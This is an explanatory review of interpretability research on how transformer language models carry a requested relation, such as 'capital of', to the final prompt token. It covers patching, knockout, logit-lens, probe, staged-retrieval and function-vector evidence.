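# How language models represent the requested relation at the final token

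## How a factual question reaches the final token

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it learns facts about the world in the process. After the words "The capital of France is", almost any current model continues with "Paris". Researchers usually split such a fact into a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an attribute (Paris). The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the attribute. Researchers who study how trained networks produce their outputs like this small task because the answer is easy to check and nobody wrote the lookup procedure by hand.

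To complete "The capital of France is", a language model has to represent that the prompt calls for a capital, rather than France's official language, currency or continent. This information has to reach the last position in the prompt, because the model computes its next word from that position only. The word there is "is", which has nothing to do with capitals or France. Since the early 2020s, researchers have studied how the relation gets to that position, what form it takes there, and whether it causes the model to answer "Paris". Almost all of this work uses models whose weights anyone can download.

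### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "The capital of France is" becomes five tokens, one per word. Rarer names are split into fragments. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Pietro Mennea", which becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Answers are split too, so many experiments score only the first fragment, such as "Wash" for Washington.

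Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a stack of layers then modifies it (28 layers in GPT-J, 48 in the largest GPT-2, two older open models behind much of the early evidence). In every layer, and at every position, the update has the same form:

new vector = old vector + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers affect one another only through what they add to it, and a later layer can delete something only by adding its negative. The vector that leaves the last layer at the token "is" therefore equals the starting vector for "is" plus the contributions of every head and MLP layer. The output layer turns that sum into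 one score per vocabulary word, and the scores into probabilities. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the score for "Paris" is also a sum, so a researcher can work out how much each component raised or lowered it.

An attention head copies information from one position to another. At the final token, "is", a head compares the vector there with the vector at every position so far and converts the matches into weights that add up to one. It then applies a fixed linear transformation to each position's vector, scales the result by that position's weight, and adds the total to the stream at "is". Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. The vector at "is" therefore affects how heavily a given head draws on "France", but what the head copies from that position depends only on the vector at "France". If one head tends to copy capitals and another languages, a representation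 of "capital of" at the final token can still influence which attribute is copied by changing which heads draw strongly on "France".

Unlike attention layers, MLP layers can't read from other positions, but they are better at combining information within one position. Because an MLP layer is nonlinear, its response to a vector that encodes both France and "capital of" can differ from the sum of its responses to each alone.

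The final token starts out as the vector for "is", as it does in "The official language of Japan is". MLP layers can't move information between tokens, so any information that distinguishes the two questions, whether about the relation or the subject, must reach the final token through attention.

The subject and relation need not reach the final token separately, however. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and in this prompt "France" comes after "capital". The vector at "France" can therefore already contain "capital of", so the model could in principle work out Paris there and the final token could just copy it. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Whyte and Xu, 2024) uses a template that prevents this, whether or not it was chosen for that reason. In "Given France, the capital of this one is", the subject comes before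 the relation, so its vector can't contain any information about the relation.

### Decoding a vector

The logit lens is the easiest way to look inside the model. It applies the model's output layer to the vector at "is" after, say, layer 20, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary. If "Paris" ranks first at layer 20 but not at layer 15, something in between probably added the attribute to the vector.

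The logit lens is unreliable on some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that on BLOOM and OPT its top-ranked word was often just the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B it over-weighted some words and under-weighted others, and diverged from the model's final output by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Their tuned lens trains a small correction for each layer and does much better on both problems. But even a perfect lens would only translate vectors into words, and the final token could represent "capital of" in a form that doesn't resemble any particular word. Failing to find the relation with a lens is therefore weak evidence that it is missing.

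A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to predict a label. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes to distinguish five relations, using five examples of each. The probes' inputs were the contributions of individual attention heads at the position just before the answer. In models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy reached 91%, compared with 20% for guessing. These contributions therefore contain information about the relation in a fairly accessible form. But Popovič and Färber point out that their analysis of which heads and tokens matter explains the probe's decision, not the language model's own computation.

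In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) distinguishes information that is available at some layer from information that controls generation, and warns that monitoring tools may confuse the two. Suppose a head copies a trace of "capital" into the residual stream at "is", and no later component responds to it. A probe will detect the trace, but deleting it will not change the answer. To test whether information controls generation, an experimenter has to change the vector and see what happens to the output.

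### Changing a vector

Activation patching, also called transplanting, replaces an internal vector in one run with the vector from another run. The donor prompt supplies the vector and the receiver prompt takes it in. Wang and colleagues call the receiver the "source" prompt, but most others use that word for the donor. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the choice of prompts largely determines what the experiment can find, because patching traces only what differs between them. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that process the landmark. Keeping the Colosseum in both prompts, but asking for its city in one and its country in the other, finds the parts that determine which attribute the model outputs, so this comparison isolates the relation.

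Moving a vector from an intact run into a damaged one tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the answer, while moving one from a damaged run into an intact one tests whether the vector it replaces is necessary. Neither result implies the other. If two heads each deliver "capital of" to the final token, damaging one changes little, so an experimenter who only damages one head at a time will conclude that neither matters. Restoring one vector at a time can also miss components that matter, and this is a bigger problem for factual recall because Paris depends on both France and "capital of". In a run that has lost both, restoring the relation alone will not bring Paris back. Models also compensate for damage, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components made up about 70% of the effect of a disabled one.

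In the best-known patching experiment, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran 1,000 factual prompts through the largest GPT-2 three times each: once normally, once with random noise added to the subject's input vectors, and once with the same noise but one internal vector restored to its clean value. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP layers accounted for most of the effect at that site, while attention mattered more at the final token.

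This map cannot show where the model represents a relation such as "capital of", because the noise was applied only to the subject and the relation words stayed intact in every run. Wang and colleagues later ran a second version with noise on the relation words. The map also depends on how the input is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the noise with a swap of subjects, "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", the sharp MLP peak around layer 16 largely flattened out. Peaks under noise were two to five times higher. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states it never normally enters, but they do not call the noise results illusory. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that MLP layers play the key role in recall in GPT-style models, as Meng and colleagues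 found, while recall in Qwen-based models is concentrated more in attention.

Attention knockout blocks attention between positions without editing their vectors directly. Geva and colleagues set the attention from the final token to chosen earlier positions to zero over a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J) and measured the drop in the answer's probability. Blocking the subject's positions in the middle-to-upper layers reduced that probability by up to 60%. The method shows when the final token needs direct access to a position, but not what information it gets from there. Information can also still reach the final token indirectly. With "capital" blocked, the final token may still get the relation from "France", whose vector could have absorbed it earlier.

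The last technique adds a vector to the stream without replacing the existing one. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-J prompts with worked examples of antonyms, averaged the final token's vector over those prompts at layer 12, and added the average to the final token of prompts with no examples. The model then produced antonyms 24.3% of the time. A successful result shows that the added vector is enough to cause a behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the model uses a similar vector without the intervention.

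A researcher may swap only the vector's component along a single direction instead of the whole vector, hoping that the direction represents "capital of". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, a 2023 paper on subspace patching, explains how such a swap can work even if the model doesn't use the direction. The direction can be a blend of two unrelated ones, one that differs between the prompts but affects nothing downstream, and one that affects the output but normally stays the same across both prompts. The blend looks like a meaningful variable because it both differs between the prompts and affects the output.

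### One transplant, worked through

Suppose the receiver prompt is "The capital of France is" and the donor prompt is "The official language of Japan is". We run the model on the donor and record the vector at the final "is" after some layer. We then run the model on the receiver, replace its vector at the same layer and position with the recorded one, and run the remaining layers. The receiver's other positions keep their own vectors, so attention heads in the remaining layers can still draw on "capital" and "France".

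The donor and receiver prompts deliberately differ in both subject and relation. If the donor were "The official language of France is", the output "French" would be ambiguous, because a vector holding the relation "language of" and a vector holding the finished word "French" would both produce it. With Japan in the donor, the first vector would still produce "French", but the second would produce "Japanese".

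| Output | Relation comes from | Subject comes from | What the moved vector contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | receiver | receiver | nothing that controls the answer |
| French | donor | receiver | the relation without the subject |
| Japanese | donor | donor | relation and subject, or the finished answer |
| Tokyo | receiver | donor | the subject without the relation |

"Paris" is the least informative of these outputs. The later layers rebuilt the answer from the words of the receiving prompt. The moved vector may have held nothing relevant, or it may equally have held a fully decodable "language of" that the later layers replaced.

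Researchers looking for a relation code hope to see the output "French". The receiver prompt never mentions languages and the donor prompt never mentions France, so the model must have combined the relation and the country after the transplant. The output doesn't show how the model combined them. The moved vector might have steered attention heads towards the language stored with France. Or it might have raised the scores of all languages while the receiver's "France" raised the scores of everything French, so that "French" gained from both. Much of the later disagreement is about how to tell these two explanations apart.

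Reading "Japanese" out of the final token's vector doesn't show whether the vector already holds the answer or still holds "language of" and "Japan" as separate pieces. At the last layer this readout is guaranteed, because the model computes its output from that vector alone. It is therefore informative only in the middle of the network, where the readout could have been something else.

An output of "Tokyo" would mean that the donor's subject, Japan, reached the final token in usable form while the relation, capital, still came from the receiver's own prompt. Agarwal ran this pairing layer by layer in four open models, but sorts outputs into Paris, French, Japanese and mixed, with no separate label for Tokyo. In the paper's other design, donor and receiver both ask for a capital. Tokyo is the expected output there if the transfer succeeds, and it shows only that something specific to Japan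 moved from donor to receiver.

A few precautions make the readings trustworthy. Wang and colleagues require that donor and receiver subjects do not overlap and that the model answers both prompts correctly without intervention. Agarwal also transplants random vectors, which should not produce "French" or "Japanese", and the receiver's own vector, which should change nothing.

### What would count as a relation code

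In this report, "relation code" means any part of the final token's state that specifies the requested relation independently of the subject. A part of the state would have to meet three requirements to count as a relation code.

1. It specifies the relation. "A place name comes next" is too coarse, because "capital of" and "largest city of" both fit it.
2. It is independent of the subject. A code taken from a prompt about Japan should work for France.
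3. It controls the answer. Changing the code changes the output in the corresponding way.

A single experiment rarely tests all of these requirements. A probe with 91% accuracy is evidence for the first but doesn't test the third. A transplant that yields "Japanese" shows control but fails on independence. Even "French" is weaker evidence for the first requirement than it seems, because a vector that encoded only "some language comes next" could have produced it. A stricter test would pair relations whose answers are of the same type, such as capital and largest city, and use a receiver subject for which the answers differ, such as Australia, whose capital is Canberra and whose largest city is Sydney. A successful transplant also shows only that the code is sufficient to control the answer. A removal experiment is needed to show that the model depends on the code in an ordinary run.

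Researchers have proposed four competing views of what happens at the final token. In the staged-retrieval view of Geva and colleagues, the relation arrives there first, and the resulting vector then extracts the matching attribute from the subject's position through attention heads. In the function- and task-vector view, one compact vector triggers the whole task. Todd and colleagues developed this view from prompts with worked examples, as did Hendel, Geva and Globerson in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). In the offset view, applying a relation means adding a fixed vector that turns a representation of France into one of Paris, much as in the older arithmetic on word vectors. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents an additive view, in which several independent contributions, some favouring capitals and some favouring things connected with France, add up to give "Paris"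 the highest score.

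## The view that the relation arrives first and selects the attribute

The idea of staged retrieval dates from 2023, when Geva and colleagues studied how a model retrieves a stored fact. One of their examples is the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which should be completed with "Apple". On their account, the early layers fill the vector at the subject's last token, "Music", with many attributes the model associates with Beats Music. The relation then passes from the words "is owned" to the final token, "by". Finally, in the upper layers, the relation at the final token is used to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector, mostly by attention heads.

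On this view, the vector at "France" can encode Paris, French, the euro and Europe all at once, whatever the prompt asks for. The relation, held at the final token, determines which of these the model extracts. Geva and colleagues say the final token's vector "queries" the subject's, in the sense that any attention head compares the vector at one position with the vectors at others. This became the standard picture. Popovič and Färber still called it "canonical" in 2026, though they added that later work has refined it.

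### Which positions the final token needs, and when

The evidence that the relation arrives first comes from attention knockout. Geva and colleagues took prompts from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, and kept only those that the model already completed correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and 1,199 for GPT-J (6 billion). They then blocked the final token's attention to one group of positions at a time, within a window of layers that they moved up through the network. One group was the subject's tokens, and the other was all remaining tokens before the final one, which they took to express the relation.

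Blocking the relation group cut the answer's probability by 35 to 45%, and blocking the subject cut it by up to 60%. The loss from blocking the relation group peaked in earlier layers, so the final token has largely taken in the relation words before it uses the subject.

The order of these drops is more reliable than their sizes. GPT-style models depend heavily on the first token in the prompt, whatever it is, so blocking it hurts the answer. That token belongs to the subject in "Beats Music is owned by" and to the relation group in "The capital of France is". When Geva and colleagues left the first position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject fell from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the steady drop from blocking the relation group fell from about 20% to less than 5%. Both peaks remained, in the same order, but much of the drop outside them had nothing to do with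 the relation.

The effect also depends on how many layers are blocked. Blocking the relation group in a single layer of GPT-2 produced no significant change. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model processes the relation over several layers. It's also possible that information about the relation can reach the final token at any of several layers, so a wider window is needed to block it completely.

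Geva and colleagues also split the prompts by word order. Subject information reached the final token in the same range of layers whether the subject or the relation came first. The two orders might have looked quite different if the model worked out Paris at the "France" position whenever "capital" came first. Blocking the relation words did more damage, over more layers, when they came before the subject, which the researchers attributed to the first-position effect.

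Later groups have repeated the knockout on newer models. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) improved on the original by marking the relation words by hand ("religion", "currency") instead of counting every non-subject token. In Llama-3.2-3B, with a window of six layers, blocking the relation words and blocking the subject both hurt predictions mainly in layers 10 to 20. The two flows therefore overlap in this model, at least when averaged over many prompts, whereas the 2023 paper found separate stages.

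Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, used 672 CounterFact facts that all their main models completed correctly. GPT-2 again depended on the relation words in very early layers and on the subject later, and Llama 3 and Mistral shared the general pattern. Endy and colleagues also adapted the knockout to Mamba, an architecture that passes a running state from token to token instead of using standard attention. Mamba models depended on the subject at about the same relative depth as GPT-2, but on the relation words only in the later layers. The relation-first order is therefore a finding about transformers, and a model can recall facts without it.

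### What the subject's last token holds

Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's last token to see what information the final token could extract from it. At layer 22 of GPT-J, the top-ranked words for "Joe Montana" included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". At layer 40 of GPT-2, those for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark".

They measured this with the attributes rate, the share of the lens's top 50 tokens that appear in a set of candidate tokens for the subject. To build each set, they retrieved up to 100 Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject and removed common words, which left around 1,100 tokens. At the subject's last token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. Averaging the subject's token vectors before the first layer gave a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in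 GPT-J.

Early MLP layers do most of the enrichment. Cancelling the MLP outputs at this position over ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 cut the attributes rate by about 88%, while cancelling the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. This may not hold for every model family, since *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* reports that attention does more of the recall in Qwen-based models.

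The attributes rate is a generous measure because it counts any token that appears in the paragraphs about the subject, so "career" and "National" can score as attributes of Joe Montana. Geva and colleagues also warn that the logit lens only approximates what a vector encodes, especially in early layers. But the view only requires that the subject's vector hold a broad mix of related material, and a rate near 50% is decent evidence of that.

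### Pulling out one attribute

The model must still get from the mix to a single answer. Geva and colleagues read each attention layer's output at the final token through the model's output layer, and counted an extraction event when the top-ranked word matched the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, attention produced at least one such event for 68.2% of the prompts, in about two layers per prompt on average. MLP layers did so for 31.3%. In 17.4% of these examples attention had already extracted the answer, and in another 10.2% it never did. The layers where attention extracted the answer coincided with those where blocking the subject had done the most damage.

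They then repeated the count with parts of the prompt blocked.

| Positions the final token could not attend to | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| everything except the subject and the final token | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| everything except the subject's last token and the final token | 44.4% | 34.8% |

*Share of prompts with at least one attention extraction event, from Geva and colleagues.*

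Extraction depends on both the subject and the relation words, as the view requires, but less on the relation words. When all the relation words were blocked, attention still ranked the right answer first for over 40% of prompts in both models, which fits poorly with the view that the relation selects the attribute. Some of these answers may still reflect the relation, because in relation-first prompts the subject's vector has already absorbed the relation words. Some subjects may also have one dominant attribute, so that a model extracts "football" for almost any question about Joe Montana.

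Attention heads do more than copy an answer that already ranks first in the subject's vector. Geva and colleagues found that at extraction events, the attribute's average rank in that vector was 999.5, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. A few very poor ranks can raise the average, so the heads may typically promote the attribute by less than this figure suggests.

Enrichment matters for this step. Giving the attention layers an early-layer version of the subject's vectors reduced extraction by up to 50%, while early versions of the non-subject vectors reduced it much less. The relation words seem to be ready almost immediately, whereas the subject needs many layers of processing. This explains why the relation can reach the final token first.

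Finally, they looked at where the mapping from subject to attribute is stored. A head's copying operation is a fixed matrix, so multiplying it by the vocabulary vectors shows which output words the head promotes for each input word. For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the attribute among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. For example, one GPT-2 head maps "iPod" to "Apple". In GPT-2 these mappings were spread over about 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. On this account, the heads store part of the knowledge, as do the early MLP layers.

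Seven GPT-2 heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts. The table for one of them, in layer 36, pairs "Japanese" with "Tokyo" and "Norwegian" with "Oslo", but also "Israel" with "Hebrew". If the table is accurate, this head would promote Hebrew for Israel even when the prompt asks for the capital, because the relation at the final token can change only how strongly the head copies from "Israel", not what it copies. The tables are approximate because in a real run the heads act on enriched vectors. But if heads like this one are common, it is harder for the relation to select the attribute cleanly than the word "query" suggests. *Summing Up the Facts* bases a rival view partly on heads that extract the same attribute whatever the prompt asks.

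The relation's role is partly an inference. Geva and colleagues observed that information leaves the relation words early, extraction happens later, and blocking the relation words impairs extraction. They concluded that the final token's vector "can be viewed as" a relation query. They did not test whether changing the relation while keeping the subject fixed made the heads extract a different attribute.

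### Noise on the relation words

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, object that this line of work looks at factual recall from the subject's side. They call the existing interpretations "seriously flawed" for neglecting what the relation contributes. In their reading, Geva and colleagues treat the relation as selecting from the subject's knowledge and ignore any knowledge that the model recalls from the relation.

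ROME, the best-known method for editing a single fact in a model, came out of the tracing work by Meng and colleagues. It changes an MLP layer's weights using the vector at the subject's last token. The work by Liu and colleagues was motivated by a practical problem with such edits, which is that they also change other facts about the subject. After ROME had edited GPT-2 XL to output that Lionel Messi is a native speaker of Chinese, the model also placed him at the football club Shanghai Shenhua. An edit that changes Marco Reus's citizenship to British also changes the model's answer about who his wife is. Liu and colleagues call this over-generalizing and attribute it to token position. In "Marco Reus is a citizen of", the subject's last token comes before the relation, so an edit there can't be specific to citizenship.

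To find out where the model processes the relation, they changed one thing in the tracing experiment. The standard version, in the notation of *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), adds noise to the subject and measures how far one restored vector brings the answer back:

effect = P(answer | noised subject, relation, restored vector) − P(answer | noised subject, relation)

Liu and colleagues moved the noise to the relation's tokens and restored the output of one MLP or attention layer at one position:

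effect = P(answer | subject, noised relation, restored output) − P(answer | subject, noised relation)

Liu and colleagues ran this on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, with further runs on GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Averaged across layers, restoring an output at the last relation token recovered 2.23 percentage points of probability in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 in GPT-J. No other position, including the earlier relation words, exceeded 0.06 in either model. In Llama-2 the last relation token also scored highest, but its average was only 0.06 points, against 0.01 or 0.02 elsewhere. They say the trend is similar across the models, but the Llama-2 effect is so small that it is weak evidence. In GPT-2 XL the active MLP layers ran from the early to the middle-late part of the network, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the model processes the relation at its last token across those layers.

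However, the last relation token in their prompts is also the final token, as they note in parentheses. In "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is", that token is "is", from which the model computes its next word. Any component that writes the answer there will score well when restored, whether or not it has anything to do with the relation. The restored output also comes from the clean run, in which subject and relation were both intact, so it may carry the answer "French" rather than the relation "mother tongue of". A prompt such as "The capital of France is, of course," would separate the end of the relation phrase from the final token. Without such prompts, the experiment shows that the processing happens at the final token, but not that it involves the relation.

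Other groups had also added noise to the relation. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) did so for 1,207 facts in GPT-2 XL, and *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (2024) uses much the same procedure. The 2023 paper reports a significant effect in the earlier layers at the noised relation tokens, where Liu and colleagues found almost none. The difference may come from what each group restored. Restoring a noised token's whole vector in an early layer directly undoes part of the noise, while restoring one layer's output does not.

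Liu and colleagues next looked at what the final token's vector contains. They adapted the attributes rate to relations, using 200 possible answers per relation from Wikidata, a public database. The list for "native speaker of" includes French, Turkish and Urdu. In GPT-2 XL, the rate, which is the share of the lens's top 50 words that are on the list, rose until about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. For "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of", the top words at layer 35 included "English", "Arabic", "Spanish", "Sanskrit" and "Hindi". Blocking MLP layers lowered the rate far more than blocking attention.

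They conclude that the model gathers candidate answers for the relation at the final token and then extracts the right one. In the 2023 account, by contrast, the candidates belong to the subject. As evidence they cite a rank correlation across layers of 0.97 in GPT-2 XL (0.73 in GPT-J) between how high the answer ranks and how many relation-related words are present. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because both quantities rise with depth and would correlate strongly even if they were otherwise unrelated. The finding that the final token comes to favour languages in general is more interesting, and it fits the additive view better than staged retrieval.

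The editing results are the best evidence for Liu and colleagues' view. They built an editor that changes a middle-late MLP layer using the vector at the final token. When they asked the edited GPT-2 XL for other facts about the same subject, it still preferred its original answer to the inserted one 78.5% of the time, compared with 41.1% after ROME. However, their edits carried over less well to paraphrases than ROME's (71.5% against 96.4%) and disturbed other subjects somewhat more.

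Liu and colleagues' editor includes a constraint to protect facts about other subjects. Without it, the score for leaving those facts unchanged fell from 68.6% to 35.1%. So an unconstrained edit at the final token spreads to other subjects with the same relation, whereas an edit at the subject's last token spreads to that subject's other relations. Liu and colleagues also compared the MLP's input vectors at the final token across prompts. Prompts with the same relation and different subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 (1 would mean the vectors point the same way), while paraphrases of a single fact averaged only 0.39. At this position, the vector seems to depend more on how the prompt words the relation than on which subject it names. However, editing results can't establish where a model stores its facts. Geva and colleagues point out that, according to *Does Localization Inform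 Editing?*, researchers can change a fact by editing weights in places other than where tracing locates it.

It is fair to criticize ROME for neglecting the relation. The criticism applies less well to the 2023 account, which includes the relation's movement to the final token as one of its three steps. The two groups actually disagree about what the relation does once it gets there.

### The interval the view predicts

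If the relation reaches the final token before the subject's attribute does, there must be a run of layers in which the final token encodes the relation "capital of" but not yet the attribute "Paris". In GPT-2, these layers should be in the middle of the network, after the relation words have had their main effect and before the heads in layers 24 to 45 finish extracting the attribute.

The logit lens gives a rough estimate of the interval between the relation's arrival and the attribute's selection. For "The official religion in Thailand is", Lu and colleagues expected the final token to decode first to "religion" and then to "Buddhism". At layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, the relation word or a close synonym ranked first in only 43.30% of English prompts. The rate at which the top word switched to the correct answer began to rise at layer 15 and peaked at layer 21. This suggests that the interval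 is typically only a few layers long, and the averages overlap enough that some prompts may have no interval. However, the lens can miss a relation that is present, and it can show a copied word that later layers don't use.

Transplants are a better test, and Agarwal later used them to time the two arrivals. If the donor prompt is about Japan's language and the receiver prompt is about France's capital, a vector taken from the interval between the arrivals should produce "French", and one taken after it should produce "Japanese". If the final token instead received the finished answer from the subject's position, the transplant would not produce "French" at any layer.

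## The view that attention heads carry a compact vector for the task

A prompt can specify a relation without naming it. After "Japan → Tokyo, Egypt → Cairo, France →", a model will usually continue with "Paris". It infers the relation from the examples, or demonstrations, without any change to its weights, a process called in-context learning. The final token is now an arrow, and it has to represent "capital of" just as "is" did in the worded question.

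In 2023 two groups found that they could take a vector for such a task from one prompt and use it in another. Hendel and colleagues copied the final token's whole vector and called it a task vector, a name borrowed from earlier work on directions in a model's weights. Todd and colleagues built a function vector from the outputs of a few attention heads. On both accounts, the model compresses the demonstrations into one vector, and later layers apply the task to whatever input comes last. Todd and colleagues compare the vector to a function reference in a program, which lets one piece of code call a procedure defined elsewhere.

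Staged retrieval covers only factual recall, while the task-vector view also covers antonyms, translation and past tenses. On the task-vector view, the same vector should work for every subject and even in an unrelated prompt, which is a stronger claim about the form of the representation.

### Separating the task from the query

Hendel and colleagues use the example "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should complete with "Yellow". They propose that the computation splits into two parts:

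output = f(query; θ), where θ = A(demonstrations)

A turns the demonstrations into the task vector θ, and f applies θ to the query ("Corn") without looking at the demonstrations again. An ordinary run guarantees neither half of this. The early layers at the arrow can attend to "Corn", so θ might depend on the query, and the later layers can still attend to "Apple → Red". The experiment therefore has to enforce the separation:

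1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and record the arrow's vector after layer L. This vector can't contain anything about corn.
2. Run the model on "Corn →" alone and replace the arrow's vector after layer L with the recorded one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish. They have access to "Corn" and the task vector but not to the demonstrations.

If the output is "Yellow", the colour relation came from the donor and the subject from the receiver, as with "French" in the transplant between questions about France and Japan. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the real query instead of using a dummy query, but accuracy was poor.

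The layer L was chosen by trying each layer on a development set and keeping the best, so the reported accuracies are for transplanting the vector at the best layer. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all the models, although they had between 28 and 60 layers.

Across 18 tasks and seven models, the procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the same model reached with demonstrations. Without demonstrations or a task vector, accuracy was only 10 to 20%. The country-to-capital task gives a more concrete picture:

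| Model | Query alone | Query with task vector | Query with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 19% | 72% | 80% |
| LLaMA 7B | 28% | 82% | 80% |
| LLaMA 13B | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 21% | 76% | 82% |

*Accuracy on country-to-capital, from Hendel and colleagues.*

The first column is well above zero because a capital is a natural continuation of a country and an arrow, so the model gets the relation right without help for roughly a fifth of countries. The method also does worse on some tasks and models. Pythia 12B reached only 58% on capitals with the task vector, against 82% with demonstrations, and the smallest Pythia reached 26% on English-to-Spanish translation, against 76%.

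Hendel and colleagues then checked whether the vector depends on the particular examples. They made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, varying both the demonstrations and the dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer to one another than to vectors for other tasks.

The logit lens also gives a list of top words for each vector. In LLaMA 13B, the list for the capitals task included "Paris", "Madrid", "cities" and "capital", although "capital" never appeared in the prompt. In GPT-J the list was mostly city names. In Pythia 12B it was mostly single letters, plus words such as "the" and "in", even though that model's vector worked more than half the time.

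### When the demonstrations disagree with the vector

Removing the demonstrations from the receiver prompt shows that the vector is sufficient, but in ordinary use the final token can still attend to them. Hendel and colleagues therefore transplanted the vector for one task into a prompt with demonstrations of another. For example, the demonstrations might map each letter to the next one in the alphabet, while the vector came from prompts for capitalizing letters.

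| Task in the demonstrations | Task in the vector | Accuracy on the first task, no transplant | Accuracy on the second task, after the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| next letter | uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| last item of a list | first item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

*From Hendel and colleagues.*

The output mostly followed the vector, even though the later layers could have recovered the original task from the demonstrations. This suggests that the model has finished extracting the task by layer L, which fits the knockout experiments, where the relation arrived early.

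The conflicting-task test is more demanding than the main one, in which a prompt such as "France →" contains no relation of its own, so a transplanted "capital of" vector has no other relation to override. But it covers only three pairs of tasks, none of them factual. A version closer to this report's question would put country-to-language demonstrations in the prompt and transplant the vector for capitals.

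Hendel and colleagues say they don't explain how the model forms or uses the task vector. They also limited the tasks to single-token outputs.

### Building a vector from attention heads

Todd and colleagues looked for the components that bring the task to the final token. Only attention can do this, so they searched among the attention heads, of which GPT-J has 448. Each prompt contained ten demonstrations, with the input after "Q:" and the output after "A:".

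For a task such as country-to-capital, the researchers ran 100 prompts with different demonstrations and queries, using only prompts for which the model ranked the right answer first. They recorded what each attention head added to the final token and averaged this over the prompts. Averaging should largely cancel out the details of any one country, leaving what the prompts have in common.

The next step was to shuffle the outputs among the examples, so that Japan might be paired with Cairo and Egypt with Rome. The prompt keeps its format and the outputs are still capitals, but the pairs no longer show a consistent mapping. Accuracy falls, but not to zero, because a model can sometimes guess the task from the type of output alone.

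**Restore one head at a time.** While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The head's indirect effect is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer:

effect = P(answer | shuffled prompt, head set to its task average) − P(answer | shuffled prompt)

They ranked the heads by this effect, averaged over 25 shuffled prompts per task and, in GPT-J, over 18 tasks. Even the best GPT-J head raised the probability by only about 5 percentage points. The top ten were mostly in the early-middle layers. They used ten because the gains levelled off around there for most tasks, but they used more in larger models, up to 100 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

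**Add up the averages.** The function vector for a task is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs on that task:

function vector for capitals = average output of head 1 on capitals + … + average output of head 10 on capitals

The ten heads are the same for every task, so the vectors for antonyms and capitals differ only in those heads' average outputs.

They added the summed vector to the final token of a new prompt about a third of the way through the network, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in the largest Llama 2. Adding it in late layers had almost no effect.

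One of the ten GPT-J heads is in layer 24, so injecting the sum introduces that head's output about 15 layers earlier than normal. Todd and colleagues tested whether this mattered by adding each head's average output at its own layer instead. The two versions did equally well on most tasks, but the layer-by-layer version was worse on translation into French and better on past tenses.

At the final token, the selected heads attend mostly to the outputs of the demonstrations, such as "Tokyo" and "Cairo". This resembles the behaviour of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Only three of the ten GPT-J heads also behave like induction heads on random repeated text.

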